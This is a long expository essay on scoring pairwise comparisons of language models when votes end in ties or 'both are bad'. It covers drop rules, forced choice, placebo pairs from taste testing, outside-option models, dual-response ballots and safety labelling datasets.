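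half-vote margin = margin among decisive votes × share of votes that are decisive

With a tie rate of 21%, a margin of 0.133 becomes 0.105, as in the table. The smaller margin is the same lead expressed as a fraction of all votes, so it is not evidence that the models are closer than they seemed.

The table also overstates the number of votes needed. An evaluator who needs 186 decisive votes has to collect about 235 in total if 21% are ties. The table gives 300 because the calculation treats half votes as coin tosses, the same mistake that reduced the power of Dixon and Mood's version of the sign test.

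Tang and colleagues found almost no link between how close two models are and whether they tie, partly because they looked at single votes. Whether one comparison ends in a tie depends heavily on the prompt and the voter, and much of that noise averages out over hundreds of votes. Knowing that two models are close might raise the chance of a tie from 11% to 21%. That would nearly double the pair's tie rate, but the next vote would still probably not be a tie.

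The two analyses also cover different gaps in strength. In the median pair in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, the stronger model takes 82% of decisive votes, a lead of about 265 Elo points. Arena tends to pair models of similar strength, so most of the votes that Tang and colleagues sorted probably involved much smaller gaps. Over small gaps, the tie rate should change little even if ties are more likely between closely matched models. With the settings used earlier for the Rao–Kupper model, the probability of a tie falls from 24.5% between equals to 22.7% at a gap of 100 points, a ratio of 0.93. This is in the same range as the drop Tang and colleagues saw in the top tenth of votes. Their nearly flat pattern is therefore weaker evidence against the chess-like reading than it first appears.

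A single tie is weak evidence that two models are equally strong, but a high tie rate over hundreds of votes suggests that they are close, unless the prompts were unusually easy.

### Two kinds of draw under one label

The two studies probably also define a draw differently. Tang and colleagues record only wins, losses and draws, while Arena voters can choose either answer, a tie or "both are bad". Ordinary ties are under 20% of votes in the large Arena samples, so Tang and colleagues' figure of 30% to 40% draws fits those samples only if they also counted "both are bad" votes as draws.

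*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* probably counts only ordinary ties in its Arena data, though it does not say how it treats "both are bad" votes. Its median tie rate is 11.4%, close to the 10.5% of votes that are ordinary ties in *DIAL*'s Chatbot Arena sample and far below the 29.8% that are either ties or joint failures. For a separate set of code comparisons, it drops both ties and "both are bad" votes. Leaving out joint failures would help to explain the stronger link between ties and how close the models are in strength. Joint failures depend on how weak both models are, so counting them as ties would obscure any relation between ties and the gap in strength.

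If joint failures are pooled with acceptable ties, very hard prompts should produce many draws, yet Tang and colleagues found no significant excess of draws at the top of the difficulty scale. One explanation is that acceptable ties become rarer as joint failures become more common. Suppose easy prompts end in an acceptable tie 30% of the time and in a joint failure 5% of the time, while for hard prompts the figures are 10% and 25%. Both groups then have 35% draws, even though joint failures are five times as common on hard prompts.

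There are also more ordinary explanations. Perhaps few of the 3,000 prompts got the highest rating, which would make the estimate for that group imprecise. GPT-4.1 rated the prompts, not the answers, so a prompt it rated as hard may have been manageable for the models. Hard prompts also produce clear wins when one model succeeds and the other fails. And a voter who can't solve the problem may not notice that both answers are wrong.

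Separating ordinary ties from "both are bad" votes would distinguish these possibilities. If the two trends cancel, ordinary ties should become rarer as difficulty rises and "both are bad" votes more common. It would also be worth repeating the prediction experiment, ignoring only ordinary ties in one run and only joint failures in another. The whole gain in accuracy might come from ignoring ordinary ties on easy prompts, and if so, the experiment doesn't support dropping joint failures. Arena's public release of votes from 2025 keeps all four labels and could be used for this work.

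### The prompts that disappear

The main objection to the drop rule is that it removes the hardest prompts from the test. An evaluator who wants to compare two models on difficult requests is left with those that at least one model handled acceptably and those where both failed but a voter picked the less bad answer. As joint failures become more common, the comparison covers less of what people asked for, and readers can't tell this from the win rate.

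Leaving out joint failures can also bias the result. Chen and colleagues point out that raising the acceptance threshold changes which comparisons end decisively. The stronger model's share of decisive comparisons stays the same only if the ones that drop out would have split between the models in the same proportion as those that remain. This seems to have been roughly true for their pairs in 2024, but it isn't guaranteed to hold for other pairs.

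The drop rule can fail, as the small example with a threshold of 5 shows. When A averaged 4 and B averaged 2, A won three of the nine combinations and both models failed in the other six. The rule discards those six, so A's win rate is 100%, which the Bradley–Terry model can match only by giving A an infinite lead. If the voter had ranked the failed answers too, A would have won six combinations, B would have won one that the rule discards, and two would have been ties. A's win rate excluding ties would then have been 86%.

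Such extreme results are less likely with votes on many prompts, and dropping joint failures will often leave the order of two models unchanged. When two models are judged only against each other, dropping joint failures always puts the same model ahead as giving each model half credit for them. On a leaderboard, dropping them can reverse a ranking because models fail together at different rates with different opponents.

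Defenders of the rule reply that an evaluator can publish the number of joint failures beside the result. From one line, such as "A won 40 of 60 decisive comparisons, with 15 acceptable ties and 25 joint failures", a reader can calculate the win rate under any other rule. The MPI-SWS site shows the number of decisive votes for each pair, but a reader also needs to know how many votes the site left out, and why.

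This answers the objection well for two models but less well for a leaderboard, because each count of joint failures belongs to a pair, and a large leaderboard has thousands of pairs. Averaging the counts into one figure per model doesn't solve the problem, since that figure depends on which other models it was compared with. A model compared mostly with strong models will have few joint failures, however often its own answers fail.

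## Requiring a choice even when both fail

An evaluator who doesn't want to lose any prompts can remove the tie option and make the judge name a winner every time. T and F are then zero, and A's win rate is W_A / N.

The main argument for this rule is that some failures are worse than others. The landlord who needed a notice of at most 50 words can trim the 70-word version in a minute, but the 110-word version needs rewriting. A forced vote records that difference. Knowing which answer failed less badly matters most when someone will repair the answer, or when a developer is choosing between two versions of a model, neither of which can do the task yet.

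Forced choice can also give the same win rate for the same lead in quality, whether the models are weak or strong. In the small example with a threshold of 5, a lead of 2 points in average quality gave a half-credit win rate of 67% between weak models but 78% between strong ones. If the judge also ranks failed answers, and guesses when two are equally good, the win rate is 78% for both pairs. However, this assumes that a judge can rank two bad answers as reliably as two good ones.

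Another argument concerns effort. A voter who faces two long, flawed answers can press "both are bad" after a glance, while a forced choice at least requires the voter to find some difference. (It can't make anyone read closely. A bored voter can still click at random, or pick the longer answer.)

Finally, forced choice yields a vote for A or B from every comparison. Only 64% of the votes in Arena's log for 2023 and 2024 were for A or B, so a ballot without tie buttons would have produced about 55% more such votes from the same number of voters.

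The extra votes from forced choice help only if judges have real preferences among the answers they would otherwise have called a draw. In the example with 100 prompts, 40 comparisons have no winner. If the judge has no preference on any of them and guesses, A gains about 20 wins and ends up near 60%, the same as under half credit. But half credit adds exactly 20, whereas guessing adds 20 give or take 3, so forced choice is slightly worse when judges are indifferent.

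### Preferences hidden behind equal scores

There is some evidence that judges do have such preferences. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) studied how well an LLM judge picks the best of several answers to one prompt. Llama models wrote the answers to prompts from Chatbot Arena, and each answer had a reference quality label. The judge, GPT-5, first scored each answer separately on a scale from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different scores, so many answers to the same prompt tied.

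Landesberg then showed the same judge 7,000 pairs of answers side by side and asked which was better.

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct choices, leaving out ties | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Correct choices, counting ties as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Recovery is the share of the possible improvement over a random pick that the judge achieves, so 0% is no better than chance and 100% is perfect selection. The most relevant result is for 3,662 pairs in which the judge had scored both answers equally although their reference labels differed. When it compared the answers directly, it named a winner in 98% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose from 66% for pairs with close labels to 94% for pairs with labels far apart.

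So the judge could often detect a difference between answers with equal scores. The same could easily be true of two answers that a judge has marked as failures, though Landesberg didn't analyse such pairs separately. The choice also wasn't strictly forced, because the comparison prompt allowed ties, but the judge rarely declared a tie.

Direct comparison does not always improve on separate scoring. When the task was to pick the best of four answers by comparing all six pairs, recovery was lower with direct comparison than with separate scoring, falling from 26% to 12% with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and from 80% to 69% with GPT-5. These tests were small, with 100 and 40 prompts, but they included all six comparisons for each prompt. An analysis of the larger dataset suggested the opposite, but almost none of its prompts had all six comparisons.

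### Ranking models without an answer key

In *Correct Looks Better* (presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference), Remeli and Hardt (2026) tested forced choice on questions with known answers. They examined whether a judge without an answer key, required to pick one answer from each pair, would rank models in order of accuracy.

Remeli and Hardt ranked between 10 and 27 models on each of five benchmarks: MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond (hard exam questions), SimpleQA (short factual questions), GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH; reasoning tasks). They removed the options from multiple-choice questions so that the models had to write out an answer. The judge saw a question and two answers, was warned that either might be wrong, and had to pick the one it was more confident was correct. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the 5,000 to 115,000 verdicts per benchmark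 and compared the resulting ranking with one based on the answer key.

With gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, as the judge, Kendall's τ between the two rankings averaged 0.80, meaning they ordered about 10% of model pairs differently. On four of the five benchmarks, they differed on 6% to 9% of pairs. Remeli and Hardt had first removed models with nearly identical accuracy, which makes the rest easier to rank, but on GSM8K, putting them back lowered τ only from 0.85 to 0.82.

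In almost 58% of the comparisons both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness could not decide the vote. When Remeli and Hardt fitted the ranking to those comparisons alone, τ fell only to 0.68, which means 16% of model pairs were in the wrong order. The votes in these comparisons still tended to favour the model that was more accurate overall. Using only comparisons with exactly one right answer gave a more accurate ranking on some benchmarks, roughly halving the share of misordered pairs on GSM8K (from 7.4% to 3.4%) and BBH (from 7.7% to 3.8%).

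Remeli and Hardt pool comparisons in which both answers were wrong with those in which both were right, in the appendix as well as the main text. Their result therefore doesn't establish that forced votes between two wrong answers provide any information about accuracy, since most of the signal might come from votes between two correct answers.

The mix of shared failures and shared successes must differ between benchmarks. If two models have accuracies a and b, the share of questions that both get wrong exceeds the share that both get right by 1 − a − b. On a benchmark where both score 90%, shared successes are far more common. On SimpleQA, the most accurate models scored around 50% and the least accurate about 4%, so shared failures should be more common. Repeating the analysis with only the both-wrong comparisons would answer the question, and Remeli and Hardt have published their code.

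### Weak judges on hard questions

The forced-choice ranking was also least accurate on SimpleQA, where it put 20% of model pairs in the wrong order. But the judge, gpt-oss-20b, could answer only 4.9% of the questions itself, far fewer than the best models it was judging. When Remeli and Hardt had it mark each answer as correct or incorrect instead, the resulting ranking put 38.2% of pairs in the wrong order.

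They repeated the comparison with other judges. The table gives Kendall's τ with the accuracy ranking on SimpleQA. These values come from an appendix, where the figure for gpt-oss-20b implies that 22% of pairs are misordered, slightly more than the 20% in the main text.

| Judge | Judge's own accuracy | τ, forced choice | τ, direct grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.3% | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| gemma-3-27b-it | 9.6% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
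| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| phi-4 | 4.5% | 0.16 | −0.48 |

Forced choice did better with three of the four weak judges. One plausible reason is that a grader needs a threshold for what counts as correct, and a weak judge may set it badly. A judge that is far too lenient can still pick the answer that looks more plausible. The exception, gemma-3-27b-it, was very lenient, passing 91% of attempted answers. But the few it rejected came disproportionately from the least accurate models, so its grades happened to produce a good ranking.

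Forced choice and direct grading were not tested on quite the same data. On SimpleQA, models often decline to answer, and Remeli and Hardt removed those cases from the forced-choice data. The direct graders still had to grade them, and phi-4 mislabelled 77% of them as incorrect. This penalised models for admitting that they didn't know, and phi-4's ranking ended up closer to the reverse of the true one. Some of forced choice's advantage over direct grading may come from this difference.

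The advantage disappears with a strong judge. Direct grading by o3 gave an almost perfect ranking. It also showed how many answers were wrong, which a forced-choice ranking can't do. Remeli and Hardt acknowledge that such a ranking "does not detect collective incompetence", because some model comes first even when every model fails.

### Repeated text as a tiebreaker

When both answers were right or both were wrong, the judge needed a cue other than correctness. Remeli and Hardt identified one, which they call echo. Echo is repetition after the final answer, as when a model repeatedly states its conclusion or invents new questions and answers them.

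One experiment tested whether echo causes a judge, o3, to reject an answer, using 500 pairs of BBH answers that had no echo. The question and answer were appended three more times to one answer in each pair. Answer A won 65% of the time in the original pairs, 29% when A had the echo, and 81% when B had it. The gap between the last two conditions was 52 percentage points overall, but only 7 points among 108 pairs with exactly one correct answer (95% confidence interval from slightly below zero to 21). The judge seems to have relied mainly on correctness when only one answer was correct, although 108 pairs are too few to rule out a moderate effect of echo.

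Echo is a reasonable tiebreaker as long as it comes from weaker models, as it usually did in this dataset. Answers with echo were more often wrong, and their share ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 98% for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. This helps explain why the ranking held up on comparisons that correctness could not decide. Repetition is also a defect for the reader.

But on a single prompt, repeated text doesn't show which of two wrong answers is closer to being right. A developer could delete everything after the final answer, and a weak model would then win more comparisons where both answers are wrong without becoming more accurate. Remeli and Hardt did not test models optimised to win comparisons. Repeated text also stops being a useful cue once all the models finish their answers cleanly, and the judge must then rely on something else.

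They did adjust the rankings for several other cues, including length, formatting and whether the answer came from the judge's own family of models, but this made little difference. That is reassuring for these benchmarks, where the judge could often rely on correctness, but less so for prompts on which nearly every answer fails.

### Answers that only look better

In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) studied misleading superficial cues using LLMBar-Adversarial, a set of 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks good but doesn't. One instruction asks for a single example that illustrates artificial intelligence. The first answer lists many applications, from self-driving cars to fraud detection, and the second describes a robot vacuum cleaner. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly chose the list because of its breadth.

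Each judge either compared the two answers directly or scored them separately. Jeong and colleagues also ran both methods on MT-Bench, which contains ordinary answers. The table shows how often each method agreed with human judgments.

| Judge | Adversarial, separate scores | Adversarial, direct comparison | MT-Bench, separate scores | MT-Bench, direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
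| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

Direct comparison was better on ordinary answers and worse on the misleading ones. GPT-3.5 scored 36%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, so it systematically favored the wrong answer.

Jeong and colleagues read the explanations behind 100 wrong verdicts and found that in 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer but chosen it anyway. Having the judge write an assessment of each answer on its own before comparing them raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 36% to 54%, but made almost no difference to GPT-4o's.

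Every pair in this test contains one answer that follows the instruction, so there is always a correct verdict. When both answers fail, there may not be one, and superficial features could matter more, as the echo experiment suggests. However, these judges date from 2023 and 2024, and the disadvantage of direct comparison shrank from 16 points with GPT-3.5 to 2 with GPT-4o, so current judges may have little trouble with pairs like these. This dataset can't show whether they are equally resistant to superficial features when both answers fail.

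### When either verdict is defensible

Sometimes neither failed answer is clearly better. Suppose one notice fits on the door card but leaves out the hours of the water shut-off, while the other includes everything but, at 110 words, is too long for the card. A reasonable person could prefer either, so a forced vote mostly records how that person weighs the two faults.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines how such votes affect evaluations. It uses "forced choice" more broadly, for any task in which the rater must select a single option, even if one of the options is a tie. As an alternative, it proposes a response set, in which the rater selects every option that seems reasonable.

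The difference matters because a single vote reflects both what the rater thinks of the answers and how the rater settles doubtful cases. Suppose 100 people read the two faulty notices. Thirty think only A can be defended as better, ten think only B can, and sixty could accept either verdict. If everyone has to choose, A could get anywhere from 30 to 90 votes, depending on how those sixty vote. And 60 votes for A could come from a group with firm opinions or from one that is almost entirely undecided.

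LLM judges settle doubtful cases differently. Guerdan and colleagues estimated how often a judge that had chosen the negative label, such as "not fluent", would also have accepted the positive one. On a summary fluency task, the estimates ranged from 10% to 53%. Two judges can therefore assess an answer the same way and still choose different labels.

Forced choices can mislead an evaluator who selects a judge by how often it agrees with them. Across 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, judges selected this way performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using response sets. The tasks involved grading single outputs for properties such as relevance and factual consistency, so the figure may not apply to pairwise comparisons. Guerdan and colleagues also had no response sets from the human raters, so they had to test a range of assumptions about what those sets would be.

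For pairwise comparisons, they recommend a clearly defined tie option instead of a forced choice. A supporter of forced choice could reply that raters will also choose a tie when they have a weak preference, and Landesberg's results suggest that weak preferences can be quite accurate. This reply is strongest when there is a fact about which answer is closer to success, as with two numerical answers to the same sum, and is much weaker for the two notices.

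### Preferences between identical samples

Food researchers can check whether a stated preference means anything by giving people two samples of the same product and asking which one they prefer. Any preference must then come from something other than a difference between the products.

Some tasting protocols require a choice even from tasters who have no preference. One is *Paired Preference*, a method sheet from the Australian Wine Research Institute for comparing two wines. Its result counts as significant if 7 out of 7 tasters agree, or 9 out of 10. These thresholds assume that tasters with no preference choose at random, so two identical wines would split the votes evenly on average.

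*Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2003), a cross-cultural study with over 2,000 consumers, describes a way to measure that baseline instead of assuming it. The researcher records how people respond to an identical pair, then tests whether their responses to the real pair differ. *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2008) applies the idea to potato chips, orange juice and chocolate chip cookies. Participants tasted both identical "placebo" pairs and different ones, and could answer "no preference" in the preference test.

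Offering a no-preference option doesn't solve the problem. According to *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, by Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, it is well established that a sizable proportion of people still report a preference between identical samples. *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics* reports that when researchers keep only the participants who respond purely to the taste of the products, they are often left with about 20% to 35% of the original sample. The study kept 80% to 90% when it used unusual instructions and questions designed to remove the implied pressure to have a preference.

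The way a researcher asks the question can matter a great deal, because people who are handed two cups and asked which they prefer may reasonably infer that the cups differ. If tasters feel pressure to pick one even when they can decline, removing the option to decline can only add to that pressure.

These findings also weaken the argument that a tie button encourages laziness, at least for tasters, who use it too little. Visitors to Arena, by contrast, chose "tie" or "both are bad" in 36% of votes, perhaps because nobody has recruited them to find a difference. Paid annotators may be more likely than anonymous volunteers to feel the pressure that tasters do.

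An even split between identical samples is fairly harmless, because it adds noise and pulls the result towards 50% but doesn't favour either side. A bias that judges share is worse, because it can move the result in either direction. In the example with 100 prompts, suppose B's answers are longer and judges lean towards length when both answers seem equally good or equally bad. If B takes 30 of the 40 comparisons without a clear winner, the two models finish level at 50 wins each, although A won twice as many of the other 60. If A's answers were longer and A took those 30 instead, A would finish with 70.

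Shared bias also appears in food tests. In *Duo-Trio Difference-Preference Test with Two Replications*, 208 consumers tasted fermented milk products three at a time. They tended to prefer the sample they had picked as matching a reference, at least in the first of two rounds. Collecting more votes narrows the confidence interval around the wrong figure without removing this kind of bias.

An evaluator can design the comparison to cancel some shared biases. The AWRI sheet lists both serving orders, and an AI evaluation can show each pair in both orders. Length is harder to balance because it is part of the answer. Shared biases are a more serious problem with an LLM judge than with a crowd, since one model judges every pair and any bias it has affects every comparison. The evaluator could adapt the placebo pair to help with this, by showing the judge two copies of the same failed answer, one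 padded with irrelevant text, and measuring how far the votes depart from an even split. The echo experiment used a similar design.

Even an unbiased preference test doesn't show whether people like the sample they choose. *Consumer Perceptions and Acceptability of Traditional Dishes*, a study of dishes made with biofortified maize and sweet potato, notes that people may dislike both samples and still prefer one. The study therefore also had participants rate each dish on a five-point scale of faces.

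## Recording joint failure as an outcome of its own

Someone who plans to rely on a model needs to know how often its answers will be unusable, which a half-credit win rate can't show. Software that uses comparisons to choose answers has the same problem. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, studied systems that generate N answers to a prompt and return the one that a scoring model rates highest. The scoring model learns from comparisons, so its scores rank the answers but don't show whether the best one is good enough. In their experiments, the number of unacceptable answers that got through more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32. Generating more answers should help, but it also gives bad answers more chances to get a high score.

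### Four shares instead of one win rate

The simplest remedy is to publish all four outcomes. Of the 100 prompts, A was better on 40%, B was better on 20%, both were acceptable on 15%, and neither was acceptable on 25%. If voters name a winner only when its answer is acceptable, readers can see that at least one model gave an acceptable answer on 75% of prompts.

The Aya project, led by the research lab Cohere For AI, used a ballot of this kind to evaluate a language model that follows instructions in 101 languages (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024, *Aya Model*). Paid annotators in seven languages compared the model's answers with those of other models. They could name a winner, or choose "Both good" if the two answers followed the guidelines about equally well, or "Both bad" if neither could fulfil the task or follow the guidelines. The guidelines put fulfilling the task first, followed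 by grammar, making sense and creativity.

Annotators could also choose "Incomprehensible prompt" if they couldn't tell what the prompt was asking for. This option is useful because without it, annotators will probably record a garbled prompt as a joint failure, even though neither model is to blame. This risk applied to Aya because most of its test prompts were machine translations that people had then corrected.

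The instructions told annotators to use the tie labels sparingly, only if they really couldn't decide. This gave annotators a reason to name a winner even when both answers were useless, if one was slightly less so. The "both bad" votes therefore probably undercount joint failures. An evaluator who wants the full count should tell annotators to check whether either answer is acceptable before they look for a preference.

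Üstün and colleagues collected the two kinds of tie separately but combined them in at least one result. They compared Aya with Aya Safe, a version trained to refuse harmful requests, on 200 ordinary prompts in each language. On average, annotators preferred Aya in 36% of cases and Aya Safe in 28%, and rated the two equally good or bad in the other 36%. For Hindi, the share of ties was 59%. They concluded that people found the two versions comparably helpful. This is reasonable as a comparison, but a Hindi speaker can't tell from the 59% whether both versions usually worked or both usually failed, even though the annotators had recorded this.

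Other projects also record joint failures but then lose that information. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), an evaluation of synthetic speech in Indian languages, offers "Both Good" and "Both Bad" but turns the votes into a single Bradley–Terry leaderboard, which doesn't show how often both answers failed. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues collected comparisons for training scoring models. Three to five annotators judged each pair, choosing one of six degrees of preference or "Neither response is valid". Wang and colleagues removed a pair if even one annotator chose that last option. That makes sense for data meant to teach preferences, but nobody can estimate from the 40,476 released pairs how often both models failed.

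Some methods don't record whether both answers succeeded or both failed. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) has a judge compare candidate solutions to a problem, with a single "no preference" option for two correct solutions or two incorrect ones. This is enough to pick the best candidate in a tournament, but the tournament still produces a winner when every candidate is wrong.

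### Zero for both models

An evaluator who wants one number per model can give both models zero for a joint failure, as the Stanford AIMS Lab does with Arena's votes. In the example, this gave A 47.5% and B 27.5%, and the remaining 25% is the share of joint failures. A leads by 20 points, the same as under half credit, so giving zero instead lowers both scores but doesn't change which model is ahead.

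Giving both models zero for a joint failure has an advantage over half credit, which benefits a model that fails alongside a weak opponent. If A's answer falls below the voters' acceptance threshold, A gets nothing under half credit when B wins with an acceptable answer, but half a point when B fails too. With zero for both, A gets nothing in either case.

The resulting score can still understate the share of prompts on which a model's answer was acceptable, because a good answer that loses to a better one also scores zero. In the example, A's answer must have been acceptable on at least 55 prompts (40 wins and 15 acceptable ties), yet its score is 47.5%. A zero for A can mean that B won or that both failed, so a reader also needs B's score to tell which.

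An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit cannot use these scores, because it has no outcome in which both models lose. Entering each joint failure twice, once as a loss for A and once as a loss for B, does not fix this. A loss for A is a win for B, so each model gets one win, which amounts to a draw with double weight. The 25 joint failures then count as 50 games, and A's fitted win rate is 72.5/125, or 58%. This pulls the models closer together than half credit does, without penalising both.

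### A hypothetical opponent

A joint failure can count as a loss for both models against a third opponent. In the Arena discussion thread that ehalit started, participants suggested counting "both are bad" as a loss to human intelligence or to a "hypothetical perfect AI" whose Elo score would appear on the leaderboard for comparison.

"Perfect" is the wrong word for this opponent. In the threshold model, a voter rejects both answers when the better one falls below the threshold. An opponent that wins exactly when this happens is one whose answer always sits at the threshold and is only just good enough. Any acceptable answer beats it or at least matches it, which determines what each vote implies:

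| Vote | A against the hypothetical opponent | B against the hypothetical opponent |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | A wins | Unknown |
| B is better | Unknown | B wins |
| Acceptable tie | A wins | B wins |
| Both are bad | A loses | B loses |

If the vote is "A is better", the voter did not reject both answers, so A's answer must have reached the threshold. The evaluator therefore has to credit A with beating both B and the hypothetical opponent. The vote doesn't show whether B's answer was nearly as good as A's or useless, so B's result against the hypothetical opponent should stay blank.

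The credits matter because they are the hypothetical opponent's only losses. If the evaluator enters only the joint failures from the 100 prompts, the opponent has 50 wins, 25 over each model, and no losses. A Bradley–Terry fit would then give it infinite strength, and its Elo rating would rise after every joint failure and never fall. If the evaluator credits the acceptable ties but omits the decisive votes, the opponent has 50 wins and 30 losses and looks stronger than both models. With all the credits, it has 50 wins and 90 losses and looks weaker than both.

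Rho and Lee build the same idea into a statistical model, using what economists call an outside option, the choice to take nothing on offer. They set the score of the outside option to zero and give each answer a score R relative to it:

P(A chosen) = e^(R_A) / (1 + e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))
P(both rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

Adding the same amount to every score doesn't affect the predictions of a Bradley–Terry model, but here it changes how often people are predicted to reject both answers, so the level of the scores has a meaning. A positive R means a voter given only that answer would accept it more often than not. Rho and Lee let the threshold vary with the prompt, since people may forgive small errors in a story but not in a factual answer.

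They convert votes into labels for testing by the same logic as the table. They label an answer acceptable if someone chose it, and label every answer offered unacceptable if someone voted to reject them all. They give no label to the loser of a decisive vote.

The model has no outcome for ties, so suppose the evaluator splits the 15 acceptable ties in the example between A and B. The shares are then 47.5% for A, 27.5% for B and 25% for rejecting both. R_A is the logarithm of 47.5/25, or 0.64, and R_B is 0.10. On the Elo scale, A is 111 points above the threshold and B is 17 points above. The model predicts that people would accept A's answer 66% of the time if it were the only one offered, and B's 52%.

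The votes alone don't determine these predictions, because nobody recorded whether the losing answers were acceptable. The method therefore assumes that removing B would not change the odds between choosing A and rejecting everything. Rho and Lee call this a tolerable approximation for their purpose, but it can be inaccurate. In the small example with a threshold of 5, each of the two weak models gives an acceptable answer a third of the time, but the method estimates 38%. For the two strong models, the true figure is 67% and the estimate is 80%. If the prompt alone determines quality, so that the weak models succeed and fail together, the estimate for them drops to 20%.

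Rho and Lee also warn against balancing the data by discarding some of the "both are bad" votes. Discarding half of them before fitting raises every score by the logarithm of 2, or about 120 Elo points. The gaps between models stay the same, but every model looks more acceptable than it is.

### Asking two questions

All these designs start from a single vote, so they lose the landlord's preference between two notices that are both too long for the door card. The evaluator can keep that preference by asking separately which answer is better and whether each is acceptable. The landlord can then report that A is better and that neither notice fits.

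Market researchers have used a similar format for about twenty years. In a conjoint study, people choose between products with different features and prices, and the researcher works out how much each feature matters to them. Many studies let people answer "none of these", since shoppers can choose to buy nothing. But Brazell, Diener and colleagues (2006) point out in *The no-choice option and dual response choice designs* that a "none" answer contains no information about which product was more attractive. In a dual-response design, people first pick a product and then say whether they would buy it.

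In two conjoint studies, Brazell and colleagues found little sign that adding or removing a "none" option systematically changed the relative appeal of the products. They also found that people chose "none" more because the products were unattractive than because the decision was difficult. If the same is true of chatbot answers, offering a "both are bad" option probably doesn't systematically change which answers people prefer, and people who choose it usually do so because they think both answers are bad, not to avoid a hard choice.

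People can consider different things when answering the two questions. *Dual Response in Conjoint Analysis* (Hung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that people took their budget into account when saying whether they would buy a product, but not when saying which one they preferred. A word limit could work the same way. A reader asked which notice is better may think about tone and clarity, and remember the door card only when asked whether the notice is usable. The paper also found that its dual-response model was 30% more efficient than a standard single-response model, so 100 respondents provided roughly as much information as 130 would have with the standard model.

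In a dual-response design, the judge picks the better answer and then says only whether that answer is acceptable. If it is unacceptable and the judge uses the same standard for both questions, the other answer must be unacceptable too, so both have failed. If the preferred answer is acceptable, the evaluator doesn't learn whether the other one is, as with Arena's ballot. If the judge uses different standards for the two questions, an unacceptable preferred answer doesn't show that both failed. For example, a judge might prefer a well-written 70-word notice that is too long for the card to a clumsy 45-word one that fits.

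In safety research, the more helpful answer can be the less safe one. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) discusses two answers to the question of how to become a serial killer. One is more helpful because it is more complete and better organised, but the other is safer because it refuses. Dai and colleagues therefore had annotators label each answer separately, as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, so both answers in a pair could be labelled safe or both unsafe. The annotators then compared the two answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

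If every answer has a label, every result against the hypothetical opponent is known. Dai and colleagues imagine a "virtual response" on the boundary between safe and unsafe, and show that training on the safety labels amounts to comparing each answer with this response in a Bradley–Terry model. Their scale measures harm, so an unsafe answer beats the virtual response and a safe one loses to it. The same approach would work for a leaderboard, with each comparison contributing one result between A and B and one for each model against the threshold.

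*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) applied this kind of labelling to answers to about 44,600 prompts, with people and AI annotating together. For *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), researchers needed pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, so they had GPT-4o mini check 43,452 pairs from *PKU-SafeRLHF*. It judged the preferred answer unsafe in 82.2% of them, because the preference marks the safer of two answers, which may still be harmful. It judged the rejected answer safe in only 2.1%, so by its judgements both answers were unsafe in at least 80% of pairs. In HH-RLHF, an older dataset from Anthropic, both were unsafe in at most 6.6%, a difference that preference labels alone don't show.

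These percentages depend on GPT-4o mini's safety judgments, and a stricter or more lenient checker would give different ones. The original labels also contain mistakes, so labels on individual answers need checking just as preferences do. In one pair from *PKU-SafeRLHF*, the answer labelled safe helped with hiding a license plate to steal fuel, while the one labelled unsafe did not.

### Joint failure and each model's own failure rate

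A published joint-failure rate depends on both how often each model fails and how much their failures overlap, but readers can easily mistake it for the models' failure rate.

Suppose A gives an acceptable answer to 60% of prompts and B to 50%, so they fail on 40% and 50%. They can't fail together more often than A fails, so joint failure is at most 40%. In general, if f_A and f_B are the two failure rates, the joint-failure rate F must satisfy

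max(0, f_A + f_B − 1) ≤ F ≤ min(f_A, f_B)

Here the lower limit is zero, because 40% and 50% sum to less than 100%, so the failures could all fall on different prompts. If the failures are independent, F is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%.

| How the failures overlap | Both acceptable | Only A acceptable | Only B acceptable | Joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same prompt | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0% |
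| Independent | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| As much as possible | 50% | 10% | 0% | 40% |

Each model's pass rate is the same in every row. Someone who can ask both models and keep the better answer needs the joint-failure rate, because they would always get a usable answer in the top row but would gain nothing from asking B in the bottom row. Someone who will pay for only one model needs that model's own pass rate, which is 60% for A.

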